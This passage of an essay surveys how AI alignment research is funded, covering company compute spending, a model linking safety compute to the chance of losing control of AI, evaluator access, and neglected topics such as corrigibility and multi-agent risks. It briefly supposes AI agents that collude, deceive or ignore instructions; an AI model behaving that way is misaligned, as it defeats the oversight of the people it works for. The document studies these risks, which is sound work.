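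Thinking Machines, an AI company that recently released open-weight models (which anyone can download and modify), offers credits for Tinker, its service for training such models further. The company's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) suggests studying whether safeguards can survive when someone retrains a model to remove them, when training on one narrow harmful task makes a model behave badly in general, and how much damage a determined attacker could do with a released model.

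These are good questions, and a company that gives away its weights also needs answers to them. Thinking Machines says it welcomes other ideas and that negative or impossibility results would be useful. But credits, like Nvidia's computing, can't be used to pay a salary, and they are nearly useless to a theorist. A doctoral student already paid by a university could use them to run a $50,000 experiment almost for free, which is a strong reason to choose a question that needs such an experiment.

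Mercor will fund startups only if they "do not sell AI training data", which rules out its competitors. The rule is understandable for a business and probably excludes few alignment researchers. Mercor's suggested topics include misalignment, interpretability and models that can detect when someone is testing them. Neither Mercor nor Thinking Machines suggests studying how AI companies make decisions, such as when managers overrule a safety team.

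Fellowships influence people earlier in their careers. Anthropic's programme, announced in December 2024, pays fellows to spend several months on a project mentored by one of the company's researchers. Fellows usually work with open models or with models they reach through the same paid access as the public, and they aim to publish their results. The programme makes it easier to start in alignment, but the project has to interest someone at Anthropic.

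Company money can also be one of several funding sources. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists the Frontier Model Forum's fund among five principal supporters, alongside Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences. A group with several funders can more easily turn down a company's preferred topic than a student supported only by a block of credits.

### Computing power as a research budget

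Access to computing can determine which alignment experiments researchers can run. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Nvidia promised British academics $50 million of computing a year, an amount Anthropic would spend in about 11 hours at that rate.

Anthropic's accounts also allow a rough guess at its spending on safety. The company estimated that safety work took about 6% of its research and development computing in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). If half of Anthropic's computing goes to research and development, the annual figure is:

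$40 billion × 0.5 × 0.06 = $1.2 billion

That is more than Coefficient Giving expects to spend on AI safety in 2026, before counting salaries. The one-half is an assumption, but Epoch AI cites reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion of its about $9.7 billion in 2025 expenses on training models, so research clearly takes a large part of the budget. The 6% is less certain because it covers one week and relies on staff's best efforts to label their work, and "safety" includes more than alignment.

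A fixed pledge of computing becomes a smaller share of a company's total as that total grows, even if the company keeps its promise. In 2023, OpenAI pledged to devote 20% of the computing it had secured so far to aligning superhuman AI over four years. If its total tripled every year, roughly the rate at which its spending on computing has grown, the pledged amount would be about 2% of the total two years later. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team responsible for this work had never come close to receiving the promised 20%. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, wrote when he left that it had sometimes struggled to get computing.

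Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models what a larger share might achieve. A company divides its computing between capability research, safety research and customers, starting with 50%, 5% and 45%. If s is the percentage that goes to safety, the company gains safety knowledge at this speed, relative to the start:

speed = ½ + ½ × √(s ÷ 5)

The first half is what the company learns without setting aside any computing, for instance by studying models already in use. The second half depends on the safety share, with diminishing returns:

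| Safety share | Speed of learning |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.00 |
| 10% | 1.21 |
| 14.8% | 1.36 |
| 20% | 1.50 |

In Gan's main scenario, humans have a 75% chance of permanently losing control of AI over 18 months. Raising safety's share of computing to 14.8%, by taking computing from customers, lowers this to 58%. Using more of the safety computing early, while taking the same total from customers, lowers it to 51%, because early knowledge reduces every later risk. If the chance starts at 25%, early use lowers it to 14%.

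These percentages follow from Gan's assumptions. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and nobody has measured the learning curve. Gan's more useful result is about whether the computing for safety should come from customers or from capability research. Taking it from capability research delays the point when that research is finished and its chips become free. If customers could use those chips immediately, the delay is a large loss, and the computing should usually come from customers. If they couldn't, it is usually better to slow capability research.

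The answer also depends on the share of computing that capability research uses now. In the model, slowing capability research is the better choice once that share exceeds 64%. At least 73% of Anthropic's spending on computing in the first half of 2026 went to something other than serving paying customers, which favors slowing it. However, that figure includes free users and the company's internal use, so capability research's share may be below 64%.

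Gan treats safety knowledge as a single product, so Gan's model can't show which alignment questions should get the most computing power. A theorist may need almost no chips, while a test on the largest AI model may need thousands. If regulators or the public judged companies by the share of computing they give to safety, companies would have a reason to prefer experiments that use a lot of it. They might also relabel work that makes models both safer and more capable as safety research. Gan finds that this overlap between safety and capability work causes far more trouble for a regulator setting a fixed rule than uncertainty about how productive safety research is.

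Anthropic calls computing "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). Verifying what the computing is used for is harder. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log every job on their chips, including the model, data and hours used, and publish totals. Dean and Larsen think auditors could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. With that error, auditors could detect a large cut in capability research, but probably couldn't check whether a company had used about 6% of its computing for safety research.

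### Access to models and permission to publish

METR accepts no payment from the companies it evaluates, but they give it free access to their models and free tokens, the units in which they measure model use. METR uses these for its own research as well as for evaluations. A company could therefore restrict METR's research even if it had never given METR a grant.

In autumn 2026 Anthropic gave METR unusually deep access. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR analysed about 11 weeks of internal data and interviewed employees. It concluded that Anthropic's models were getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. No outsider could have learned this from public information.

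Anthropic could remove anything that was not already public from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove details that could speed up other AI developers. That is plausible, because any competitor would be interested in a report on what makes AI research faster. But other researchers can't check how METR reached its conclusions.

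METR had secured the right to publish its main conclusions about risk freely, and to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. Readers therefore at least know that important evidence is missing. A student with a less formal arrangement might have no right to disclose that.

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to place evaluators from several outside organisations in the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. This could greatly improve checks on Anthropic's claims, but it would do much less for researchers outside the chosen organisations.

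Companies also decide what their own staff publish. Delaney and colleagues suggest that safety work might stay private because it could help competitors build better models, help attackers get around safeguards or affect national security. They add that staff may not have time to write a paper. Interpretability research is fairly safe to publish, but a new way to defeat a model's safeguards may not be, so counts of papers probably understate the work on attacks.

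At least one company appears to have become more restrictive. Strauss and colleagues found that public AI research declined between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. They cite reporting that the company might be holding back research for competitive reasons, but note that it was also changing from a pure research laboratory into one with a major product. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* reports that safety researchers its author knows at Google DeepMind say it is getting harder to obtain resources or permission to publish. This evidence doesn't show how many alignment results the company has kept private.

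### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press.

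The three dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was part of his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. Someone can break a confidentiality rule while doing legitimate work with an evaluator, and a company can enforce a real rule more harshly against people who have annoyed it. To judge this case, outsiders would need to see the rules, what the three shared, and how OpenAI had treated similar breaches. Whatever the reason, employees who are unsure what they may tell an evaluator now have a strong incentive to say less, which would make it harder for evaluators to know what to ask.

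### How good is the companies' case?

The companies can make a strong case for doing much of the alignment research themselves. They can study their newest models before anyone else, and they have records of how people use those models. They also have a commercial reason to solve alignment problems, because a model that ignores instructions or lies to its users is a bad product.

The argument from access is strongest for questions about unreleased models and about how AI agents behave inside a company. But companies choose whom to let in, so the argument also supports giving outsiders more access. Many questions don't need the newest model. Delaney and colleagues think universities may be particularly suited to interpretability, because researchers can improve its methods on smaller models. Working at a company doesn't guarantee access either. As noted earlier, some company staff have said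 they had little more than academics.

Companies have a commercial incentive to solve some alignment problems. Work on human feedback produced better chatbots, and companies publish a lot on accuracy. The incentive is weaker when a fault pleases the customer, as flattery does, or harms someone else, as misinformation does. It is weaker still for dangers that may appear only in much more capable systems. A company may also stop studying a method once it works well enough on its own product, even though others would benefit from knowing why it works and when it fails.

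Profit can't explain everything the companies do. They published 19 papers on interpretability when it had little immediate commercial value, and Delaney and colleagues note that concern about large-scale risks was an important reason for founding all three companies. Universities, which don't depend on sales, can neglect problems too. They published almost nothing on persuasion, perhaps because they lacked data that companies could share.

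### Sponsors and research questions in medicine

Medicine has much better evidence on how sponsors affect the questions researchers ask. *The Influence of Industry Sponsorship on the Research Agenda* (Fabbri et al., 2018) reviewed 36 studies, many of them about health. Nineteen compared research topics by sponsor and showed that companies tend to favour questions that could lead to something they can sell. A drug company, for example, has little reason to test whether exercise works as well as its new pill.

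Seven of the other studies used companies' internal documents, including those of tobacco firms, and found that the companies had tried to steer whole fields towards topics that supported their legal and political positions. In the remaining ten, researchers described their experiences and were generally aware that sponsors could influence their priorities.

Sponsors can also influence results through their choice of question, even when the methods are sound. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) found that industry-sponsored studies of drugs and devices were about a third more likely than others to reach conclusions that favoured the sponsor's product. Yet these studies did no worse on standard quality checks, and were better at keeping participants and staff from knowing who had received which treatment. One possible explanation is that a sponsor can compare its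 drug with a weak alternative. Similarly, an AI company could carefully test a safeguard against attacks that are too easy, and a reviewer who checked only the methods might see nothing wrong.

The comparison has limits. Many of the medical studies compare sponsored and unsponsored work at one point in time, so the differences they find may arise partly because sponsors chose researchers who already shared their interests. Regulators also require drug companies to run trials before selling a product, which explains some of what those companies fund.

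AI companies could have more influence over research than drug companies do, because independent doctors can often buy an approved drug and test it, while outsiders can't inspect a closed model's weights without the owner's permission. Their influence could also be weaker in one respect, because a company that loses control of a dangerous model it trained may be among the first to suffer, which gives its managers a reason to want bad news early.

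## Which kinds of alignment work are underfunded

People often call a kind of research underfunded without saying how much money it should have. They could mean any of three things:

1. The topic gets less money than experts' priorities imply.
2. Funders turn away good proposals on it.
3. The next dollar would do more good there than elsewhere.

Suppose experts would split $30 million equally among three topics, but funders split it like this:

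| Topic | Money | Good proposals turned away | What another $1 million would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $2m | 0 | Very little, because everyone able to do the work already has a grant |
| B | $10m | 40 | Pay for projects much like those already under way |
| C | $18m | 2 | Finish an experiment that answers an important question |

Topic A is underfunded by the first standard, B by the second and C by the third.

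Counting rejected proposals can understate how underfunded a topic is, because researchers may not apply when no funder seems interested. Coefficient Giving also says it turns down good proposals in general, so by this measure almost every topic is underfunded to some extent. Donors should care most about what the next dollar would achieve, but estimating that requires guessing the results of research that doesn't exist yet.

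### Where the money has gone

Most breakdowns of funding by topic come from outsiders who sort public grant lists. One of these, *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, found that 68% of Open Philanthropy's $28 million in technical grants in 2024, about $19 million, went to evaluations and benchmarks. It projected that all other technical work would get $10.8 million over the full year, down 83% from $62.1 million in 2022. Its author worried that the field would become very good at noticing dangerous systems without stopping anyone from building them.

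Most of the evaluation money came from one call for proposals on benchmarks, so the 68% mainly reflects a single decision. It is also a poor guide to current funding, because Open Philanthropy's next big technical call covered 21 research directions, and it has since made far larger grants for other kinds of work.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 grants are harder to sort because the breakdown by cause classifies whole organisations. About $29 million of the $34 million went to organisations working on AI, but that includes policy and advocacy as well as alignment research. About $2.6 million went to biosecurity, and the rest to causes such as longevity and forecasting.

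*A Genealogy of AI Safety* (2026) covers more funders. It compiles individual grants made up to June 2026, totaling $763.6 million, and assigns most of them to research directions. Fieldbuilding got $326.1 million, evaluations $96.7 million and interpretability only $1.04 million. The paper concludes that interpretability gets about 37 times as much attention from researchers as its funding would predict.

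These totals are too unreliable to support that conclusion. The evaluations figure includes $76 million for government bodies in Canada, Australia, the United States and the European Union, which also do other work. It includes only $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy, although the 2024 analysis found about $19 million in a single year. The interpretability figure is probably far too low, because general grants to organisations that study interpretability usually don't carry that label.

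A new count for 2025 and 2026 would miss even more funding. Coefficient Giving's main public list of AI grants showed $240.6 million for 2026 when Manifund checked it in the autumn. Manifund names three missing grants: $160 million for Resolution, more than $70 million for Redwood Research and $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman's institute for mathematicians. Together they total about as much as everything on the list. Sorting the listed grants by topic would suggest that theory was still getting very little, even though the funder's largest AI safety grant had just gone to Resolution, an organisation built around theory.

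### What experts would fund

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked researchers to rate 105 technical areas of AI reliability and security. They invited 515 people, mostly authors of important papers in those areas, and 53 took part between December 2024 and March 2025. Respondents picked the subjects they knew and rated their agreement with two statements about each area, from 1 to 5:

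- *Importance:* solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage.
- *Tractability:* an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

Multiplying the two averages gave each area a score out of 25. Forecasting which new abilities appear as models grow came first, with 21.25 (5.00 × 4.25). Tests of whether models help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons came second, and tests for deception and related behaviour came third. Nine of the top 15 areas involved evaluating, detecting or monitoring harm. So Open Philanthropy's heavy spending on evaluations in 2024 was closer to what these experts wanted than its critic might have expected.

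The importance ratings help with the first standard for underfunding. The tractability ratings help with the third, because to give them respondents had to judge what additional money would do. The two ratings can support opposite conclusions about the same area. Access control, which keeps unauthorised people from using or stealing models, scored 4.75 for importance but only 2.75 for tractability. Respondents thought it mattered a great deal but that $10 million would not achieve much.

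Small differences in rank mean little. Only three people rated the importance of the top area, and four rated its tractability. Managing conflicts between different values ranked 10th based on four people's ratings, and would have tied for 14th if one of them had lowered one rating by a point. Different people rated different areas, presumably often their own. Another 29 areas, including every area under fairness, privacy and ethics, got too few ratings to rank, so their absence does not mean experts thought them unimportant.

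The table shows the survey results alongside the money funders have publicly earmarked for seven kinds of work people often describe as neglected. The amounts come mainly from Manifund and exclude general grants to organisations, which could add a lot to some of them.

| Kind of work | Closest survey areas, ranked out of 76 | Earmarked money found for 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Theory of agents and corrigibility | Decision theory 53rd, embedded agency 59th | $170m for mathematical work more broadly, about $0.2m for corrigibility |
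| Studies with human participants | Human–AI interaction 57th | None |
| Interactions among many AI systems | 7th, 8th, 11th, 17th and 18th | One joint call worth up to $10m |
| AI welfare | Not in the survey | No published total |
| Philosophy and social science of values | 10th, 19th, 21st, 30th and 37th | No separate total |
| Work outside the US and UK | Not in the survey | About $100m planned by Astralis for 2026 |
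| Independent researchers | Not in the survey | $16m from BlueDot and Manifund, partly for organisations and biosecurity |

### Mathematical theory of agents and corrigibility

Theorists had good reason to complain in 2024, when the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had pioneered the mathematical study of idealised agents, moved from technical research to communications and policy. When Geoffrey Irving and colleagues launched Resolution in 2026, they wrote in *Resolution (fka Sequent)* that alignment had no large organisation focused on theory. They thought AI companies had settled on too few approaches, most of them purely experimental.

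Resolution initially hoped to raise $100 million to $150 million, and Coefficient Giving offered more. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million, plus $52 million that depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing Resolution needs. The process took six weeks from the first conversation. The grant is slightly larger than Coefficient Giving's total funding for technical AI safety research in 2025, although Resolution will presumably take several years to spend it.

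The $10 million for Tsimerman's institute is further evidence that priorities have changed. There were smaller signs earlier. Open Philanthropy's list of grants, *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, includes one to the University of Texas at Austin for work on AI safety and computational complexity theory. Britain's Alignment Project funded mathematicians and learning theorists in its first round. One grant went to a Stanford team that, according to the UK AI Security Institute, is trying to make the outcome of training easier to predict. RESI, a new nonprofit whose founders include cryptographers, aims to define safety properties precisely and then design systems that provably have them.

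The low survey rankings for theory may already be out of date. Resolution's founders argue that AI models can now make real progress in mathematics, and cite the disproof of one of Paul Erdős's conjectures about distances between points. Proofs also let researchers check whether an AI system's work is right, which makes theoretical work easier to automate. The survey respondents rated tractability more than a year before the founders made this argument, when $10 million would have bought much less theoretical work.

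Mathematical theory as a whole no longer looks underfunded relative to experts' priorities. If anything, it now gets more than the 2025 survey would justify. But the money may not reach every part of the field. Resolution's list of possible research areas includes agent foundations, as one item under game theory, but not corrigibility (making AI systems accept correction). The founders say the final list will depend on whom they hire.

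The evidence that corrigibility is neglected is stronger. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) lists six research agendas that address it, compared with 24 on the difficulty of specifying human values. The Corrigibility Research Fund had awarded $207,000 in grants and prizes by the end of September 2026, so another $1 million would be almost five times that amount. The fund turned down more than 90% of its first applicants, but nobody has published how many of those proposals were good. Corrigibility is therefore probably underfunded by the first standard, but only possibly by the second.

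Resolution's founders also admit that it may compete with small theory groups for experienced researchers, and they don't plan to hire people who still need much mentoring. The grant includes a small budget for supporting research elsewhere, which may help these groups a little.

### Studies with human participants

Some alignment questions, such as whether a person can supervise a model that knows more than they do, eventually require studies with human participants. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) investigated why such studies are rare by surveying 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewing 17 of them.

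In every discipline analysed, researchers valued studies with human participants more than their current practice would suggest. When asked to rate what held them back on a scale from 0 to 4, they gave lack of time an average of 2.6, lack of funding 2.3 and lack of participants 1.8. More funding could partly relieve the lack of time, because a grant can pay for assistants. But it can't do much about slow ethics approval, and many nonprofits and companies have no ethics board. One nonprofit manager gets around this by paying for student fellowships at universities.

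Studies of people can cost far more than computational ones. One interviewee estimated that a computational paper costs less than $1,000. Another had to abandon a $300,000 study of how people work with AI, using methods from neuroscience, after losing a major grant. These figures come from only two people, and the first almost certainly leaves out salaries. If each project also needed $50,000 of a researcher's time, the totals would be about $51,000 and $350,000, or roughly seven to one instead of 300 to one. Computational experiments that retrain large models would narrow the gap further. Even so, a funder who compares proposals by the number of papers they promise will rarely choose the human study.

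Technical researchers were also less enthusiastic about human methods than researchers who study AI in its social setting. Bo and colleagues compared ratings of human methods with ratings of alternatives such as automated benchmarks. In their model, the advantage of human methods for a serious existing risk was 0.74 points among the social researchers and 0.42 among the technical ones. For a serious future risk such as human extinction, the kind that the main alignment funders care about most, the technical researchers had almost no preference between human methods and the alternatives, with an advantage of only 0.09 points for human methods.

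Some of their doubts are reasonable. Several interviewees, including some who favour human research, thought existing experiments with AI users were badly designed. Companies also update models so often that a slow study may describe a system nobody uses any more.

Bo and colleagues partly blame the way funders word their calls for proposals. They think technical topics, such as those in the Alignment Project, discourage people from proposing human studies. If so, counting rejected proposals would not reveal the problem. But the Alignment Project did fund cognitive science, and one interviewee who reviews grants had noticed funders becoming more open to social research.

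Human studies are probably underfunded, judged by the priorities of the people Bo and colleagues surveyed, but those people may not be typical. Most came through one conference that mixes safety and ethics, and people who dislike such studies had less reason to respond. O'Brien and colleagues' respondents, by contrast, ranked human–AI interaction 57th. The case for more funding is strongest where simulated people would be a poor substitute for real ones, as in tests of human supervision.

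### Interactions among many AI systems

AI agents that are safe separately might still collude, spread errors to one another or destabilise a market. Research on these dangers has the strongest support in the expert survey of any topic here. All the areas that O'Brien and colleagues grouped under multi-agent interactions ranked in the top 30. Most of these areas had five to seven raters each, more than many other high-ranking areas had. Delaney and colleagues counted company papers up to mid-2024 and found none on the subject.

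The main source of dedicated money is the 2026 joint call from Google DeepMind and its partners. It offers at most $10 million, about half a percent of what Manifund expects AI safety funders to give in 2026. The survey respondents were asked about an extra $10 million for each area, which would total about $50 million for the five areas in the table.

Other money is harder to trace. Macroscopic lists cooperation between advanced AI systems among its priorities, but its $100 million limit for 2026 covers everything it funds. Resolution is planning work on game theory. The Alignment Project has backed economists at Yale and MIT who study how rules, incentives and limits on memory could keep AI systems under control. Some of Nvidia's computing for British research on agents will probably go to research on groups of agents too.

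Even if these sources added several times the value of the joint call, research on interacting agents would still get a small share of funding for a subject that experts rated so highly. It is the clearest case of underfunding by the first standard. Tests and security for groups of agents ranked 7th and 8th, but the related field of mechanism design, the theory of setting rules so that self-interested agents behave well, ranked only 64th.

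### AI welfare and the topics Good Ventures left

AI welfare research is the study of whether AI systems could have experiences or interests that matter morally, and how people should treat them if they do. Some of the donors who fund alignment research also fund this work, though it is not alignment research in the strict sense. It is the best-documented case of the field's largest donors declining to fund a topic that their own advisers wanted to explore.

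In 2024 Good Ventures decided to stop funding a handful of topics, worth less than 5% of its annual giving, and to pause entering new areas. Open Philanthropy's staff had been interested in funding research on whether digital minds deserve moral concern, but *An update from Good Ventures* says that Good Ventures did not plan to pay for it and invites other donors to get in touch. It also predicts that the opportunities left would let other funders do more good with their next dollar than before.

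Dustin Moskovitz explained in the comments that the energy needed to think about and defend each topic, "a resource I consider finite", was a bigger burden than the money. Moskovitz had not become convinced about insect welfare, for instance, and wanted someone who felt strongly about it to take over. These reasons are understandable for one donor, but they are unrelated to the quality of the research.

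Readers could not find a full list of the abandoned topics and had to piece one together in the comments. It included wild animals, insects and shrimp as well as digital minds. Other donors filled some of the gaps:

- The Navigation Fund agreed to support Rethink Priorities' insect welfare work through 2026.
- Rethink Priorities, a research nonprofit, raised some money for work on digital sentience but no long-term commitments, according to *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures*. The same post guesses that it had lost significant funding for that work.
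- Longview Philanthropy has had a private fund for digital minds, and Macroscopic includes AI welfare in its AI programme.

On 1 October 2025, Open Philanthropy's chief executive announced that Good Ventures was open to supporting work on digital minds again. It would also consider more right-of-centre AI policy and some research on long-range strategy and the future, case by case.

By the second standard, AI welfare was very likely underfunded between these two decisions, because staff who wanted to fund it could not use their main donor's money. There is no good evidence that it is still underfunded. Manifund gives no totals for what Longview and Macroscopic spend on AI welfare, and O'Brien and colleagues did not ask about it.

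### Philosophy and social science of values

An AI system that follows its users' intentions perfectly still needs some way to handle users who disagree with each other. Philosophers, economists and political scientists have long studied this problem, and the survey respondents rated it highly. Managing conflicts between values scored 4.5 for importance and 4 for tractability, and aligning AI with several sets of values at once scored 4 for both. Only four people rated each of the five areas on values, so these scores reflect the opinions of a very small group.

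*Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* lists 24 agendas on specifying values, four times as many as on corrigibility, which suggests that work on values is not neglected. But some of these agendas may be technical projects that take the philosophical question about values as settled, so that question could still be neglected.

Funders outside the field may have more money for related questions than alignment funders do. In October 2025, ten American foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, announced Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million fund, according to Granted AI's *State of AI Grants 2026* (2026). The fund's priorities are democracy, education and protecting creative work. A political philosopher might well get funding there to study how AI should represent citizens who disagree, but probably not to study how to train a model to do it.

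A shortage is most plausible for that combination of philosophy and machine learning, because reviewers may struggle with proposals that join distant fields. Collaborators are also scarce. The ten philosophers and other normative researchers in Bo and colleagues' survey rated lack of collaborators 2.1 out of 4, making it one of the biggest obstacles to human research. Judged by experts' priorities, the philosophy and social science of values is perhaps underfunded, but the evidence is much weaker than for research on interacting agents.

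### Work outside the United States and Britain

Researchers outside the United States have fewer places to apply. For example, AI Forge accepts only American institutions, and Mercor's safety fund accepts only applicants based in the United States or Britain. Resolution will have its main office in Berkeley, although some staff will work from London, Melbourne and other places.

Funding for other regions has grown quickly. Astralis, which focuses on Europe and Asia, had mobilised more than $60 million in 2026 by August and aims to grant $100 million in 2027. The GTR AI Safety Fund in Berlin has no geographic limits. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* counts $66 million for government bodies in Canada, Australia and the European Union. The Alignment Project is British but drew applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries.

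AI safety as a whole therefore no longer looks neglected in Europe and the richer parts of the Asia-Pacific region, but alignment research there still might be. Astralis's named grantees include the Singapore AI Safety Hub and two groups that work mainly on law and governance, and much of the government money pays for institutes that test models. A technical researcher in Munich may find that most of the local money is for policy.

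None of the 13 funders in Manifund's table concentrates on Africa or Latin America. It is hard to tell from surveys of experts' priorities whether this is a problem, because they cover topics rather than places. Acceptance rates by country would be more useful. If the UK AI Security Institute published them for the Alignment Project's 800 applications, outsiders could at least see whether distant applicants did worse in the same competition.

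### Independent researchers

For years, the Long-Term Future Fund was one of the main places for individuals to get a grant. Through 2024, it made 100 to 200 grants a year, totaling about $5 million to $6 million annually. Its public database lists only 20 grants for 2025, totaling $1.2 million. In August 2026, the fund announced that it was closing, and its managers said this was partly because of institutional friction over grants to individuals.

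Small grants have since recovered. BlueDot Impact has already given away more in 2026 than the Long-Term Future Fund did in a normal year. But BlueDot's grants average about $7,000, while the Long-Term Future Fund's averaged very roughly $37,000. A typical BlueDot grant can pay for equipment or a few weeks of someone's time, but not a year of research.

BlueDot also makes larger grants, but mainly to people moving into the field or starting something new. Someone who has worked independently for five years and wants to continue fits neither description well. The Transformative AI Fund, which replaced the Long-Term Future Fund, makes grants of the right size, typically $10,000 to $150,000, but it began with about $1 million and had published no grants by November. Manifund and the GTR AI Safety Fund also accept applications from individuals, so an experienced independent researcher has several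 places to apply, though most are small or new.

The best evidence that small projects are underfunded comes from grantmaking.ai's first round, in which reviewers endorsed at least 58 projects that got no money. The average award was $30,303, so funding 58 projects at that level would have cost about $1.8 million, or 0.1% of what Manifund expects AI safety funders to give in 2026. Some of these projects belonged to organisations, some may have found money elsewhere, and the reviewers may have been too generous. But even if only half of the endorsements were sound, a donor could have funded 29 good projects for less than $900,000.

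## What earlier fields show about funders and research agendas

It can take decades to learn what a field lost when its funders rejected an idea. In some older fields the outcome is already fairly clear, and six of them help test claims about alignment funding, such as that a dominant funder can kill a good idea, or that industry funding steers scientists away from studying the industry's faults.

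### Neural networks

A neural network learns from examples by adjusting the strengths of the connections between simple units. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, but from the mid-1960s to the mid-1980s most AI researchers preferred programs that manipulate symbols according to rules. People often blame American military funders and one influential book for the delay in neural network research.

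Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell, developed the perceptron, an early neural network, in the late 1950s, mainly with money from the Office of Naval Research (ONR). Marvin Denicoff, a former ONR official interviewed for Olazaran's *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991), said ONR could offer $40,000 or $50,000, while ARPA (now DARPA) could offer hundreds of thousands or even millions. ARPA backed symbolic AI at a few laboratories, including Marvin Minsky's at MIT, and never gave Rosenblatt that kind of money.

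In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, which proved that a perceptron with a single layer can't do some simple tasks. In the easiest example, there are two inputs, x and y, each either 0 or 1. The perceptron outputs 1 if ax + by is greater than a threshold t, and 0 otherwise. Suppose we want a 1 only when exactly one input is 1:

- When both inputs are 0, the output must be 0, so t ≥ 0.
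- When only one input is 1, the output must be 1, so a > t and b > t.
- When both inputs are 1, the output must be 0, so a + b ≤ t.

But if a and b are both greater than t, then a + b > 2t, and 2t ≥ t because t isn't negative. That contradicts the last condition, so no choice of a, b and t works. A second layer solves the problem. One unit detects whether at least one input is 1, another detects whether both are, and the output unit subtracts the second result from the first.

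When Minsky and Papert published *Perceptrons* in 1969, nobody had a good general way to train networks with several layers. They wrote that their "intuitive judgement" was that extending the perceptron to more layers would be "sterile", though they thought the question deserved research. Many readers took the book as proof that neural networks were hopeless. Minsky and Papert wrote it partly to influence funding, because they thought work on neural networks was wasting money and researchers' effort.

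The book can't have caused the collapse alone, because many researchers had already left the field. A group at the Stanford Research Institute lost its funding in 1966 and switched to robotics. Bernard Widrow, another pioneer, had moved to antennas and telephone systems. Denicoff said Rosenblatt had failed to attract larger grants well before 1969. A colleague of Rosenblatt's also blamed the Mansfield Amendment, which required research funded from the 1970 military budget to have direct military relevance.

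It is unclear what more funding would have achieved. Marshall Yovits, the other former official, thought a large perceptron would have been pointless with the hardware of the time. Yovits and Denicoff had their own decisions to defend, but a commenter on *The perceptron controversy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, similarly argues that getting neural networks to work 20 years earlier would probably have taken an unaffordable amount of silicon. This is a good reason not to have built big machines in 1970, but a weaker reason for neglecting theory, which needed little hardware. Paul Werbos's 1974 thesis described a way to train networks with several layers, but the method became widely known only in 1986.

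The Science Research Council, Britain's main funder of university research, relied on one outsider to assess AI. Its chairman asked James Lighthill, a mathematician best known for work on fluids, to report on the field. In *Artificial Intelligence* (1972), Lighthill set out to describe how the field looked to a lay person after two months of reading. According to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025), he saw real gains in factory automation and in the use of computers to study the mind and brain, but dismissed "pure" AI research.

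Many people have held the Lighthill report largely responsible for a sharp slowdown in AI research. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, argues that Lighthill was applying a lifelong belief that the best research is closely tied to practical problems. Agar also shows that the council that commissioned the report steered Lighthill early on. An outside reviewer has no friends in the field to protect but may still have strong opinions about what science is for, and a funder can choose one whose opinions it likes.

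Neural networks became popular again in the late 1980s and then fell out of favour. In the early 2000s Geoffrey Hinton proposed a programme on neural computation to the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which now also backs Britain's Alignment Project. CIFAR (2024) lists Yoshua Bengio and David Fleet among its other proposers. According to CIFAR's *Our story*, Hinton was leading the small programme by early 2004. In 2012 he and two students won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and companies soon began investing heavily in neural networks.

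CIFAR naturally emphasises its own part in the revival of neural networks, but faster chips and larger image collections also mattered. Still, the case is good evidence that a second funder with different tastes can sustain work on an unfashionable idea. It is less encouraging for researchers the funder doesn't already know, because Hinton had been a member of CIFAR's first programme, which began in 1983.

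### Molecular biology

The Rockefeller Foundation is often cited as an example of what a rich funder with a strong opinion can do. Before the Second World War, private foundations were the most important patrons of American academic science, as Kohler explains in *The Management of Science*. Government and industry spent more, but on research they designed and carried out themselves. Alignment funding is similar today, if AI companies spend as much on their own staff as they seem to.

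Warren Weaver, a mathematician, ran the Rockefeller Foundation's natural sciences division. From 1933 he favoured biologists who used the tools of physics and chemistry, at the expense of every other science the division might have supported, according to *A report on scientific branch creation*. The Rockefeller Archive Center calls this "top-down science". Weaver tried the names "vital essences" and "experimental biology" before settling on "molecular biology" in 1938, 15 years before Watson and Crick worked out the structure of DNA. Scientists who moved into the field in the mid-1940s still thought they were taking a gamble.

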